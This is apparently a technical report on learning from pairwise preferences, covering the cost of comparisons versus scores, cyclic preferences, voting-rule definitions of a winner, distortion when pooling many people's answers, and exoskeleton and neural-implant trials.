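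They then set a budget of 800 units, with each duel using 1 unit and each score using 1, 3, 5 or 7. The budget always allows 800 duels, but the number of scores it allows falls from 800 to 267, 160 and 114. When a score uses 1 unit, this is the original test, in which scores did better. That advantage shrinks as each score uses more units. They conclude that comparisons become preferable once they are "sufficiently cheaper", but the text doesn't state a break-even ratio.

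A rough calculation suggests where to expect it. Under the logistic link, a duel against an option of known utility carries information of at most 1/4. A score with noise variance σ² carries 1/σ². One score is therefore worth at least

4/σ² duels.

The scores in the Ackley test had noise variance 1. With the same noise, one score of a catalyst would be worth 4 duels if the contest was close, 9.5 if the gap was 2, and about 150 if the gap was 5. These figures are only a guide, because an optimiser doesn't need to measure every gap equally well, and because both versions of Thompson sampling widened their random draws by an amount that worked well in practice instead of the amount in the theorem.

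The test is also small for a method designed for huge ranges. Even at a ratio of 7, the budget covers nearly two scores for each of the 63 mixtures, so a chemist could measure every mixture and have money left. The example is motivated by the saving from ranking two mixtures by early signs of a reaction, but a simulator with access to the yields can't show how often a chemist would rank them correctly that way.

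In the studies described earlier, the specialists in Chinese painting spent about 6.7 seconds on each score and 8.5 seconds on each comparison, so a score took about 0.8 times as long as a comparison. For the lawyers, who scored documents against a detailed checklist, the ratio was about 2.5. Both ratios are below 4, so both groups would do better to score if their scores were as accurate as those in the Ackley simulation.

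People's scores may be much noisier than that, which can make comparisons the better choice. If a score costs r times as much as a comparison, comparisons are more efficient when σ² is greater than 4/r, at least when the two options are close in utility. The threshold is a standard deviation of about 1.3 for the lawyers' ratio and about 2.2 for the painters' ratio, on the scale where a gap of 1 means the person picks the better option 73% of the time. These thresholds assume that the errors in the scores are independent, so shifts in mood would strengthen the case for comparisons.

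For the thermostat, comparing each new setting with the previous one takes about as long as scoring it, so r is close to 1. On these grounds alone, duels would then be worth using only if the occupant's scores had a standard deviation of at least about 2, which is the full difference in utility between A and C. If the occupant has to sit through both settings again for every duel, r falls to about 1/2 and the threshold rises to 2.8.

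## What if no single utility function fits the answers?

Suppose the occupant of the room now chooses between three set-ups, a, b and c, which differ in temperature, fan noise and draught. From best to worst, they rank the set-ups a, b, c for temperature; b, c, a for quietness; and c, a, b for freedom from draughts. In each duel they pick the set-up that is better on two of the three criteria. They therefore prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

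No utility function can produce these answers, because f(a) > f(b) > f(c) > f(a) is impossible. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making* credits the psychologist Amos Tversky with pointing out that an ordinal utility scale requires transitivity. The requirement still applies when answers are noisy. If a beats b more than half the time and b beats c more than half the time, then f(a) > f(b) > f(c) under any link function, so a must also beat c more than half the time.

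### Fitting a utility to a cycle

Suppose the occupant makes mistakes, so that each of the three preferences shows up in 70% of duels. We fit the Bradley-Terry model to a large number of answers, spread evenly over the three pairs. At the best fit, each set-up's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each set-up wins 70% of its duels against one alternative and 30% against the other, so it wins half overall, which is what equal utilities predict. The fitted utilities are therefore equal and every predicted probability is 0.5, however many answers we collect.

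The search also has no target. Sharma and colleagues show that a continuous utility on a compact range always has a Condorcet winner, but here every set-up loses to another one. If we choose a as the benchmark anyway, showing c twice has a dueling regret of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so a search could beat the "best" option indefinitely.

Uneven data make the problem harder to see. If the search happens to compare only a with b and b with c, the fitted model puts a first and predicts that it beats c 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes the same point about reward models for language models: when preferences cycle, the top-ranked option depends on which pairs are in the data. In preferential Bayesian optimisation the acquisition rule picks the pairs, so it can determine the winner.

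A simple check is to add up the log-odds around the triangle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is a difference in utility, so the log-odds of a beating b, b beating c and c beating a must sum to zero. In the example they sum to 3 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 2.54. With roughly nine duels per pair, that sum would be two standard errors above zero. An optimiser with fifty duels could check one triangle this way, but it would usually have to plan the repeated duels, because the usual rules rarely repeat pairs often enough.

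### How often do real preferences cycle?

A few cycles are no evidence against a utility function. Suppose the temperatures A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. If someone compares each pair once, the three answers form a cycle 12.7% of the time. Someone who answers by tossing a coin produces a cycle 25% of the time.

Observed rates are often lower than this. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, people compared motives, and 178 of 2,223 triads (8%) were intransitive. Even when they ordered things by age, height and weight, which are measurable quantities, 2.6% of triads were intransitive, so some cycles are plainly mistakes. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* reports an average rate of 4% among 94 students who could also answer "equally important". Rates varied widely between the students: about 60% had no violations, but one had a rate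 of 55%.

The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cycle "a over b, b over c, c over a" is as probable as its reverse, whatever the utilities. For the occupant with the 70% preferences, the two probabilities are 34.3% and 2.7%. The Bradley-Terry model therefore can't explain a strong tendency to cycle in one direction.

One candidate is a person whose ranking is always transitive but changes from moment to moment. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tests this idea with an inequality that any mixture of rankings must satisfy:

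P(a beats b) + P(b beats c) − P(a beats c) ≤ 1.

A cycle with probabilities of 0.6 passes, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, even though no fixed utility can fit it. The highest probability that passes is 2/3, so the occupant's 0.7 fails, with a total of 1.1. But telling 0.7 from 2/3 at two standard errors would take about 250 duels per pair, and the study had 15. A changing utility is much harder to rule out than a fixed one.

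Researchers who take the noise view argue that earlier work counted cycles without an adequate model of error. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticised a numerical index of intransitivity for this reason and used probabilistic models of transitive choice to reclassify the participants of an earlier study. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, allowed for decision errors and found no substantial or systematic cycles in choices between health states. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations as relatively rare, but says they may appear when one test mixes different motivations.

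By contrast, Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed gambles for which cycles would make sense. For example, one gamble might pay 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, a second 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but the first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle without making a mistake.

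*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times as well as choices to separate preferences from noise. Among the cycles for which the method could identify the preferences, 19% in one data set and 14% in the other reflected intransitive preferences. The rest could be explained without them.

Language models show a similar range. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models from 2023 compare three other models' responses to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences cycled on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences cycled on 21% to 23%, not far below the rate for random choices. Position bias caused some of the cycles, even though each judge saw every pair in both orders. Averaging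 GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions left no cycles among 20 models.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested preferences between outcomes instead of judgements of quality. The probability of a cycle fell as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest.

A utility function is a sensible starting point for one person adjusting one thermostat. Cycles are more likely when options differ in several respects and the person focuses on different ones in different comparisons.

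### Other definitions of the best option

If there is no Condorcet winner, the search needs another goal. Take a lopsided cycle in which a beats b with probability 0.9, b beats c with probability 0.6, and c beats a with probability 0.6. The usual definitions of a winner give different answers:

| Target | Definition | Winner here |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | Beats every other option more than half the time | None |
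| Copeland winner | Beats the largest number of other options | Three-way tie |
| Borda winner | Has the highest average win probability over the range | a |
| Von Neumann winner | A lottery over options that no option beats on average | a 1/6, b 1/6, c 2/3 |

If the answers come from a single utility with one maximum, all four pick that maximum, and the lottery gives it probability 1. The choice among the four matters only when no single utility fits the answers.

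Each definition has its own regret. For a Condorcet winner, it is the dueling regret defined earlier. Copeland regret is the gap between the share of rivals the winner beats and the share the options shown beat. In the lopsided cycle, every option beats one rival, so no duel has any regret, including b against itself. The Copeland score ignores margins, which also makes it hard to learn, because an option gets full credit for winning 50.1% of its duels with a rival and none for winning 49.9%.

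Borda regret uses average win probabilities instead. If an option's duel against itself counts as one half, as before, the scores are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.5 for c. A duel between b and c therefore has a Borda regret of 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15, where 0.45 is the average of their two scores.

The Borda winner can lose to the Condorcet winner. Suppose a beats both b and c 51% of the time, and b beats c 95% of the time. Then a is the Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 0.507, but b is the Borda winner with 0.647 because it beats c so often.

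Borda scores also depend on what else is in the range. In the lopsided cycle, replace c with six nearly identical versions of it. The scores become 0.475 for a, 0.525 for b and 0.5 for each version of c, so b goes from the lowest score to the highest. Extending the range of a continuous dial in one direction can have the same effect. Anyone who uses a Borda score has to decide which options each one should be compared against.

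Adding copies doesn't change the von Neumann winner in this way, because the copies of c split its probability of 2/3. Option a ties with itself, beats b by 0.8 (90% wins minus 10% losses) and loses to c by 0.2, so its average margin against the lottery is 0.8/6 − 0.2 × 2/3 = 0. The average margin is also 0 for b and c, so no option beats the lottery.

Such a lottery exists for every finite set of options, as a consequence of a standard theorem about two-player games. Social choice theory, which studies voting rules, calls it a maximal lottery. The corresponding regret asks how well the best single challenger would have done against everything the search showed:

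max over x of Σ [P(x beats x_t) + P(x beats x_t') − 1]/2.

With the 70% cycle, showing a in every duel gives a regret of 0.2 per duel, because c would have beaten it 70% of the time. Showing a, b and c equally often gives no regret, because every challenger would have won half its duels. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use the same idea to measure the quality of a lottery. They call the measure exploitability and count wins minus losses, which doubles the figures.

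A website can easily choose each visitor's page by lottery. A lottery is a strange recommendation for an office heating system, because the occupant wants one set-up and would notice it changing every morning.

### Modelling the pair directly

To find any of these winners, the model must be able to represent a cycle. González and colleagues place a Gaussian process on the pair (x, x'), so the function that determines the win probability takes both options as inputs. In principle, the modelled preferences then don't have to fit a single utility function.

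Their target is the soft-Copeland score. Despite its name, it is a Borda-type score, because it averages win probabilities instead of counting victories. They call the option that maximises it the Condorcet winner. That is correct when a utility exists but not in general, as the example with 51% and 95% shows.

Their best-performing rule, dueling Thompson sampling, chooses each duel in two steps:

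1. Draw one random set of win probabilities for all pairs from the posterior. Average each option's probabilities over its opponents and pick the option with the highest average.
2. Keep that option fixed, and pick the opponent for which the model is least certain of the win probability.

The averages are integrals with no simple formula, so the method approximates them with a sample of opponents. If the occupant's preferences follow the 70% cycle, each set-up has a true score of (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5. Different set-ups will keep coming first in the random draws, and the final recommendation will be arbitrary. This is still less misleading than the result from the utility model fitted to two of the three pairs, which would have identified one set-up as the best with high confidence.

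González and colleagues simulated all the answers in their experiments from a utility function, so the results don't show whether the method's extra freedom helps when no single utility function fits the answers.

Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, address that case. They keep only one restriction on the preference function: swapping the options must reverse its sign. Their kernel multiplies similarities where the dueling kernel adds them:

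k_G((x₁,x₁'), (x₂,x₂')) = k(x₁,x₂)·k(x₁',x₂') − k(x₁,x₂')·k(x₁',x₂).

If the kernel k on single options is rich enough, functions built from k_G can approximate any continuous, bounded preference function that goes to zero at infinity, including those with cyclic preferences.

We can compare the two kernels using the earlier similarities of 0.6 between neighbouring temperatures and 0.2 between A and C:

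| | Dueling kernel | General kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of (A,B) with (A,C) | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Correlation of (A,B) with (B,C) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variance of h(A,B) + h(B,C) + h(C,A) | 0 | 0.64 |

The last row measures how much the preferences can cycle. Under a utility function, the three differences must add up to zero, so their sum has no variance. The general kernel allows the sum to be positive or negative.

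*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) takes a less drastic approach. It repeats a simulation by Chau and colleagues and adds a version with several utilities, in which one option is better than another only if it dominates the other across those utilities. The occupant's three criteria would then leave a, b and c unranked instead of ranked in a circle.

### The price of allowing cycles

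With a utility function, the result of one duel helps predict how the same option will do against every other opponent. Suppose A beats D, and E resembles neither A nor D. Under the dueling kernel, the differences h(A,D) and h(A,E) have a correlation of 0.5, because A's win suggests that A is good. Under the general kernel the correlation is zero, so A's win over D is no evidence about a duel with E, which might be the kind of option that A loses to.

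An unrestricted model also has more to learn. A utility over 100 options has 99 free differences, while an unrestricted model has 4,950 win probabilities, one for each pair. If each option is instead described by two continuous inputs, a utility takes two inputs and the unrestricted model takes four, because it compares two options at once. With the squared exponential kernel, going from a thousand queries to a million then multiplies Γ(T) by 32 for the unrestricted model, compared with 8 for the utility.

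Computing time is a smaller worry for an optimiser. Chau and colleagues note that the kernel matrix could have a row for every pair of items but needs rows only for the pairs that someone has compared. With fifty duels, the matrix is the same size under either kernel.

They simulated contests between 30 items with five features each, in which hidden states determined which utility function decided each contest. With several states, the utility model's accuracy fell sharply, while the general model's stayed fairly stable. The utility model was more accurate when there was one state and few comparisons, as in a short search with a single consistent person.

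On real data, the general model predicted held-out results better on average in all four cases:

| Data | General model | Utility model |
|---|---|---|
| Contests between chameleons | 78% | 51% |
| Contests between flat lizards | 83% | 80% |
| American football matches | 59% | 51% |
| Citations between computer science papers | 74% | 66% |

The difference for the lizards was not statistically significant, and on football an ordinary logistic regression did better than both, with 65%. Chau and colleagues conclude that violations of a consistent ranking are ubiquitous in real preference data. But none of these data sets records what a person likes. A lizard's fighting style can work against some opponents and not others, but that is poor evidence about whether a person's preferences between temperatures will form a cycle.

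They also cite work by Zoghi and colleagues on comparing search engines' ranking methods, where cases without a Condorcet winner far outnumbered cases with one. This evidence is closer to human preference, though each comparison combines many searches, and combining answers can itself create cycles.

### When the answers come from many people

Suppose three colleagues share the room. One ranks the set-ups a, b, c; another ranks them b, c, a; and the third ranks them c, a, b. These are the rankings that the single occupant had for temperature, noise and draught, but now each belongs to a different person. If a randomly chosen colleague answers each duel, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each two times out of three. This is the Condorcet paradox, in which each person is consistent but their pooled answers form a cycle.

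Pooling causes trouble even with only two options, where no cycle is possible. In an office building, 60% of people prefer a by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer b by 10. Everyone answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. The share of duels that a wins is

0.6 × μ(2) + 0.4 × μ(−10) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.528.

The average utility difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8, so *b* is better on average. But a single utility function fitted to the pooled answers puts *a* ahead by 0.11, and more data will only reduce the uncertainty about this wrong ranking.

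The minority's answers are already nearly unanimous, so a stronger preference among them would have almost no effect. If they preferred b by only 2, a would win 57.6% of the duels. Raising the gap from 2 to 10 lowers this to 52.8%, and raising it to a million would leave it at 52.8%. The strength of the majority's preference matters more. If the majority preferred a by 1 instead of 2, a would win only 43.9%, and the pooled answers would favour b.

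The figure of 2.8 assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everybody. But duels measure utility in units of a person's own noise, so someone who appears to prefer b by 10 may just answer very consistently. The results below assume a common scale, which simplifies the theorems but is a strong assumption about people.

### The voting rule hidden in the Bradley-Terry model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a fitted utility means when the data leave out something that affects the answers, which they call hidden context. The missing information may be who answered or when, so a single occupant with different tastes in the morning and the afternoon poses the same problem as two people.

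They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda scores. This is because the fit, as seen earlier, matches each option's predicted wins to its actual wins, and options with higher fitted utilities have more predicted wins. The fit therefore ranks options by how often they win, so anyone who fits the model to pooled answers is in effect using the Borda voting rule, even if they didn't intend to.

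When each person answers without error, an option's Borda score is the average percentile at which people rank it among all the others. Mean utility averages the utilities themselves. An option that a few people desperately need can have a high mean utility and a low Borda score, because those people can rank it no higher than first, however much they need it.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. A few users need that information badly. A chatbot that follows the fitted utility leaves the information out, although including it would give users higher utility on average.

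The two rankings agree if people's variation around the mean is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, provided that distribution meets a mild condition. This could hold for small, unrelated differences in taste. It fails for Pell Grants, where opinions vary far more about one topic than about the others.

The Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by mean utility even when the majority prefers the option with the higher mean utility in every pair, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with a constructed case. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by mean utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. In their model people never make mistakes, so their answers contain no information about how strongly they prefer one option to another. Answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model do contain some, but the office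 example shows how quickly it is lost.

A voting rule also gives people reasons to answer strategically. Under Borda, a person whose favourite is option a and who fears that option b will win can help a by voting against b in every duel, even when they prefer b to the other option.

### How much utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage using distortion, a concept from social choice theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's choice, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a shared parameter β determines how consistently people answer. On this report's scale, β is the largest possible utility gap.

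They prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. The proof uses a population whose answers reveal nothing. Take β = 10. One special option is worth 1 to 4.8% of people, who value everything else at 0. The rest value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every duel is a fifty-fifty draw and the special option looks like all the others. Its average utility is 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other option.

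The von Neumann winner achieves this limit exactly. By definition, the option with the highest average utility can't beat it more than half the time. The tangent and chord that limited the conversion between dueling regret and utility regret also convert this bound on win rates into a bound on average utilities, and the distortion is the ratio of the two lines' slopes.

The corresponding proof for the Borda winner needs this step twice, which squares the bound:

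| Largest utility gap, β | Von Neumann winner | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for Borda may be much lower than the bound. Gölz and colleagues show that for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the value for the von Neumann winner.

These are worst cases, but the optimal method can also choose badly in an ordinary one. In the office building example, a wins 52.8% of duels, which makes it the von Neumann winner. When utilities are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, with each person's worse option at 0, the average is 0.12 for a and 0.40 for b. The distortion is therefore 3.3, which is within the guarantee of 5.

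Like any percentage of a utility, distortion depends on the unknown additive constant. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would make the averages 1.12 and 1.40 and their ratio only 1.25, so a distortion figure means little without a justified zero point.

Asking each person several questions might allow a better method, because one person's answers are linked. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that an elaborate rule could use these links to find the special option. Their limit still applies to rules, including Borda and the von Neumann winner, that give little or no weight to an option that loses to every other one.

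### Keep the utility or drop it?

Some researchers respond by keeping the utility and modelling how it varies. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each option a distribution of utilities, for example with mean m(x) and variance s²(x). The probability that a beats b becomes

Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(s²(a) + s²(b)) ).

The variance here represents disagreement, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate. In a simulated test, half the population valued some options highly and the other half valued them at zero. The method gave those options a large variance, while an ordinary fit followed the Borda score and didn't show the disagreement. A designer can investigate the disputed options or avoid them. This approach also made a language model's reward function less likely to favour harmful responses.

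This approach keeps the advantages of a utility, including a single recommendation and generalisation from few duels. But the impossibility result still applies. With only two options and one pooled win rate of 52.8%, no model of the variation can be used to infer that the minority cares five times as much.

The alternative is to drop the utility and treat the choice as a game, as in Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024. Two players each choose a lottery over responses, and each tries to have its response preferred to the other's. The solution is a von Neumann winner, usually with a penalty or limit to keep it close to an existing model.

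The argument for it is its robustness. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion guarantee holds however the comparison pairs are sampled and however tight the limit is, whereas standard reward fitting under such a limit can have a distortion that grows exponentially with β. Sensitivity to sampling is a concern in preferential Bayesian optimisation because the algorithm concentrates its duels on a few promising options.

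The cost is that the answer may be a lottery. Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning from human feedback, in which the players move in turn. A leader commits to an option, and a follower sees it and replies with the option most likely to beat it. Without a penalty, the leader solves

max over x of min over x' of P(x beats x').

MaxMinLCB uses the same kind of game to choose its duels, with lower confidence bounds in place of the true probabilities, whereas here the game defines the final answer.

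Suppose 40% of colleagues rank the set-ups a, b, c, another 35% rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 25% rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b 65% of the time, b beats c 75% of the time, and c beats a 60% of the time. The Nash solution is a lottery with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for a, b and c. The Stackelberg leader picks a outright, because its worst opponent beats it only 60% of the time, compared with 65% for b and 75% for c. The follower replies with c.

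The follower is useful if people can reject the first suggestion. With three equally common rankings, two draws from the Nash lottery include a given person's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. With a leader and follower, the figures are 67% and 100%, because the follower moves round the cycle without repeating a suggestion. For three known set-ups, a building manager could get the same result by showing each one once. The advantage is more plausible for a language model, which has too many possible responses to list.

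Both games need a good estimate of the win probabilities, which Pásztor and colleagues list as a key limitation. Neither game accounts for how strongly people prefer one option to another. If 60% of the building prefers a by 2 and 40% prefers b by 10, the Nash lottery and the Stackelberg leader both pick a, just as the fitted utility does. The better choice of method depends on whether the answers contain cycles, which game-theoretic methods handle, or disagreement, which modelling the variation can reveal.

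Knowing which groups people belong to can help more than either. Brodkey and colleagues learn a single policy that uses each person's groups to choose their lottery. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the policy gives every group the optimal distortion guarantee at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the method is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method on human ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per respondent. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a single Nash lottery.

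In a building with individual heaters, the 60% could have a and the 40% could have b. With a shared system, the manager must choose one for everyone, and so needs to know how much each group cares. If the data record who answered, ten duels per person would show one group picking a about nine times out of ten and the other picking b every time. That is enough to identify the two groups, but not to tell whether the smaller group prefers b by 5 or by 10. To find out, the manager would have to ask that group something other than which option they prefer.

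## What has been shown with real people and with language models?

Most tests of the algorithms with regret bounds involve no people. Researchers choose a utility function, and a computer draws every answer from the Bradley-Terry model, which the theorems also assume. This is true even when the underlying data are real, as with the Yelp reviews and the catalysts' hydrogen yields. The thermal comfort test by Xu and colleagues also used no real occupants. They took the utility from a standard engineering formula for comfort and simulated the occupants' answers.

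Simulated answers are useful for comparing algorithms because researchers can repeat the same search many times. But these answers meet every assumption of the theory and are never affected by fatigue, so a good result shows only that the algorithm works if people answer as the theory assumes.

Adding noise to the simulation doesn't solve this problem. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) made their simulated answers less and less reliable, and their method still worked up to a moderate level of noise. But every noise level used the same logistic curve that the method fits, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle a person who changes their mind halfway through.

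### When people replace the simulator

*Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tested with people a search method that earlier work had tested with a simulated user. A retinal implant produces spots of light whose size, shape and brightness differ from patient to patient. The researchers described these differences with 13 parameters and assigned each of 17 sighted students a random set of values. In each duel, a student saw two simulations of how a digit might look to an implant user and picked the one closer to, say, "number eight". The algorithm estimated each student's parameters from 60 duels.

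Because the researchers had set the true parameters, they could measure how far the images were from the target. The error fell during the search but ended at 0.27, compared with 0.07 in the earlier simulations. The students picked the same image as the simulated user in only about half of the duels, the rate expected from random choices. The simulated user favoured the image with the smaller pixel-by-pixel error, and people evidently judge digits differently. Some of the disagreement may also come from duels between nearly equal images.

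The search still helped. In 39 further duels, students compared images from the personalised system with those from simpler ones, and 16 of the 17 students preferred the personalised images. When the true parameters lay outside the system's training range, 14 of 17 preferred them. One of the alternatives was the same system with average parameters instead of personal ones, which is the right baseline for testing whether asking the person was worthwhile. So the method worked despite answers that the simulation had failed to predict, but the simulation was a poor guide to the accuracy of the result.

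### Checking a recommendation when nobody knows the utility

Most applications have no true parameters to compare with. Several of the human studies tuned exoskeletons, and each needed its own way to check the result.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, adjusted the step length of an exoskeleton that does the walking for its wearer. Each wearer compared each gait only with the one before, because people had trouble remembering more than two. The wearer could also ask for longer or shorter steps, and the algorithm recorded this as a preference for the suggested gait over the current one.

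The 2020 study extended the method to six parameters. With ten values per parameter, a full grid would contain a million gaits, too many for the model to update between trials. The algorithm therefore drew a random line through its current best estimate and considered only the gaits on that line and those already in its data. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) and *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* both studied lighter devices that assist the hips of someone who is already walking.

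| Study | People | Parameters | Comparisons per search | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019 | 3 | 1 | Up to 19, plus suggestions | Blind ranking of the predicted best, average and worst gaits | All three people's rankings matched |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | 6 | 6 | Up to 29, plus suggestions | Four duels per person against random gaits | Won 20 of 24 |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 12 | Duels against altered versions of the winner | Failed for four people when the rise times changed |
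| *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* | 5 | 6 | 20 | Duels against random settings | Won 90.7% |

None of these results is likely to be luck. Three people guessing at random would all produce the predicted ranking once in 216 tries, and random choices would favour the recommended gait in at least 20 of 24 duels less than once in a thousand. Each person's result is much weaker evidence, because someone choosing at random would prefer the recommended gait in all four duels once in 16 tries. Of the six people in the 2020 study, four preferred it in all four duels, one in three and one in only one.

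Beating random settings is also an easy test. If a person never makes mistakes, a setting's win rate against random settings equals the share of the range that it beats. A gait that wins 83% of the time could therefore be in the top sixth of the range but well short of the best. Mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%, so the gait may actually rank somewhat higher.

Comparing the recommendation with a good default setting would be more useful, but it takes many more duels. If the recommendation is better by 0.5 units of utility, it wins 62% of the time under the logistic link, and it takes about 67 duels to put that rate two standard errors above one half. Four duels are enough against random settings only because those settings are often much worse.

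Ramella and colleagues used a harder test, comparing each person's preferred setting with a copy that had one feature changed. The changes were large. Peak torque moved by 2 newton metres in a range of 3, and timings moved by 7 percentage points of the walking cycle in a range of 10. Most people chose the original, but four failed the test when the change was in how quickly the assistance built up. This may be harmless, because if people barely notice a change that big, their utility is nearly flat in that direction and a wrong value lowers it only slightly.

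Their model assumes that utility is a linear function of the six features, so its maximum is always at one end of the range. All eight people ended up with hip-extension assistance that peaked near the earliest permitted time. They may have liked early assistance, as people in other exoskeleton studies did, but this model could not have found a best value in the middle of the range.

The description of the experiment with the highest win rate in the table gives two validation duels per search in one place and five in another. Five fits the percentages, because five people, three walking speeds and two searches at each speed make 30 searches, or 150 duels, and 136 wins would be 90.7%.

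The same experiment supports the link function in one respect. People chose the random setting more often when its torque curve resembled that of the recommended setting. The comparison model predicts this, because similar settings should have similar utilities.

The studies differ in how they handle a wearer who has no preference. The algorithm in the 2020 study recorded nothing, while the one in the newer study recorded one vote for each setting. The newer study's researchers say this leaves the estimated utilities unchanged and reduces the uncertainty, but the utilities stay exactly the same only when the model already rates the two settings equally. Otherwise, the two opposite votes pull the estimates together, which is sensible because the wearer has just said that the settings feel the same.

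None of these human trials included a second search that used randomly chosen pairs. So the results show that a few dozen answers can lead to a good setting, but not how much the acquisition rule contributed.

### Does the body agree?

Instrument measurements can check the chosen settings without relying on the person's answers. With the settings from *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, people used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than when they walked without the exoskeleton, and their heart rates were 6.3% to 7.6% lower. Only two or three people took part in these tests. The tests also didn't include the obvious alternative, the same exoskeleton with one standard setting for everybody.

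Another alternative is to let people tune the device themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, 11 people adjusted four parameters until they were satisfied, which took an average of 10.9 minutes and about 30 settings. Their energy use was 16.6% lower than when they wore the device without assistance. A search with 20 algorithm-chosen duels took about 21 minutes, including the final check, but it covered six parameters. We can't tell from two separate experiments which approach is better, but a search by duels should have to beat self-tuning, at least when there are few parameters.

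Energy use is a doubtful proxy for preference. *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* reports that the smallest change in metabolic rate people could notice averaged 22.7%, with large differences between individuals. The savings above are smaller, so many wearers probably based their choices on something else. In the 2019 gait study, preferences could not be inferred from energy use because the exoskeleton supplied the effort.

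Mechanical measures did somewhat better. Ramella and colleagues found that people picked profiles in which less of the motor's power worked against their movement. In the 2020 gait study, one measure favoured dynamic walking, in which the body tips forward into each step. It correctly predicted all of one person's preferences but only one in eight of another's. A second measure, which favoured keeping the weight over the feet, predicted all of the second person's preferences, so optimising either measure for everyone would have made someone uncomfortable.

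### Patients, and duels that last a day

In medicine, a comparison can take far longer. *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives* describes a trial in which people with spinal cord injuries used one stimulator setting all day at home. In the evening, they reported whether they preferred it to the previous day's setting, and the researchers built preference maps from the answers. At each clinic visit, the researchers loaded 15 settings for testing. At one comparison a day, a search that needs 50 comparisons takes about seven weeks.

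A patient's condition can change in that time. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a 2025 review, compares the procedure to trying on glasses. It notes that doctors have no standard objective function to optimise instead. It also warns that results are hard to reproduce because patients' needs change. An algorithm that assumes a fixed f would treat a real change as noise and average the old preference with the new one.

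Poor options also matter more when the person is a patient. *Personalizing Dual-Target Cortical Stimulation with Bayesian Parameter Optimization* reports on one woman with pain after a stroke, who received stimulation in two areas of the brain. While her doctors tried out electrodes and settings, she had side effects including twitching, numbness and difficulty speaking. The report describes the treatment as successful, but a single case has no comparison group. Beyeler et al. (2025) tested preferential Bayesian optimisation in simulated vision and then with one blind volunteer, who had an implant in the visual cortex and judged which of two stimuli was brighter. The published cases show that the procedure is feasible with patients, but larger trials would be needed to show that it works better than a clinician's usual adjustments.

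### Asking about more than two options

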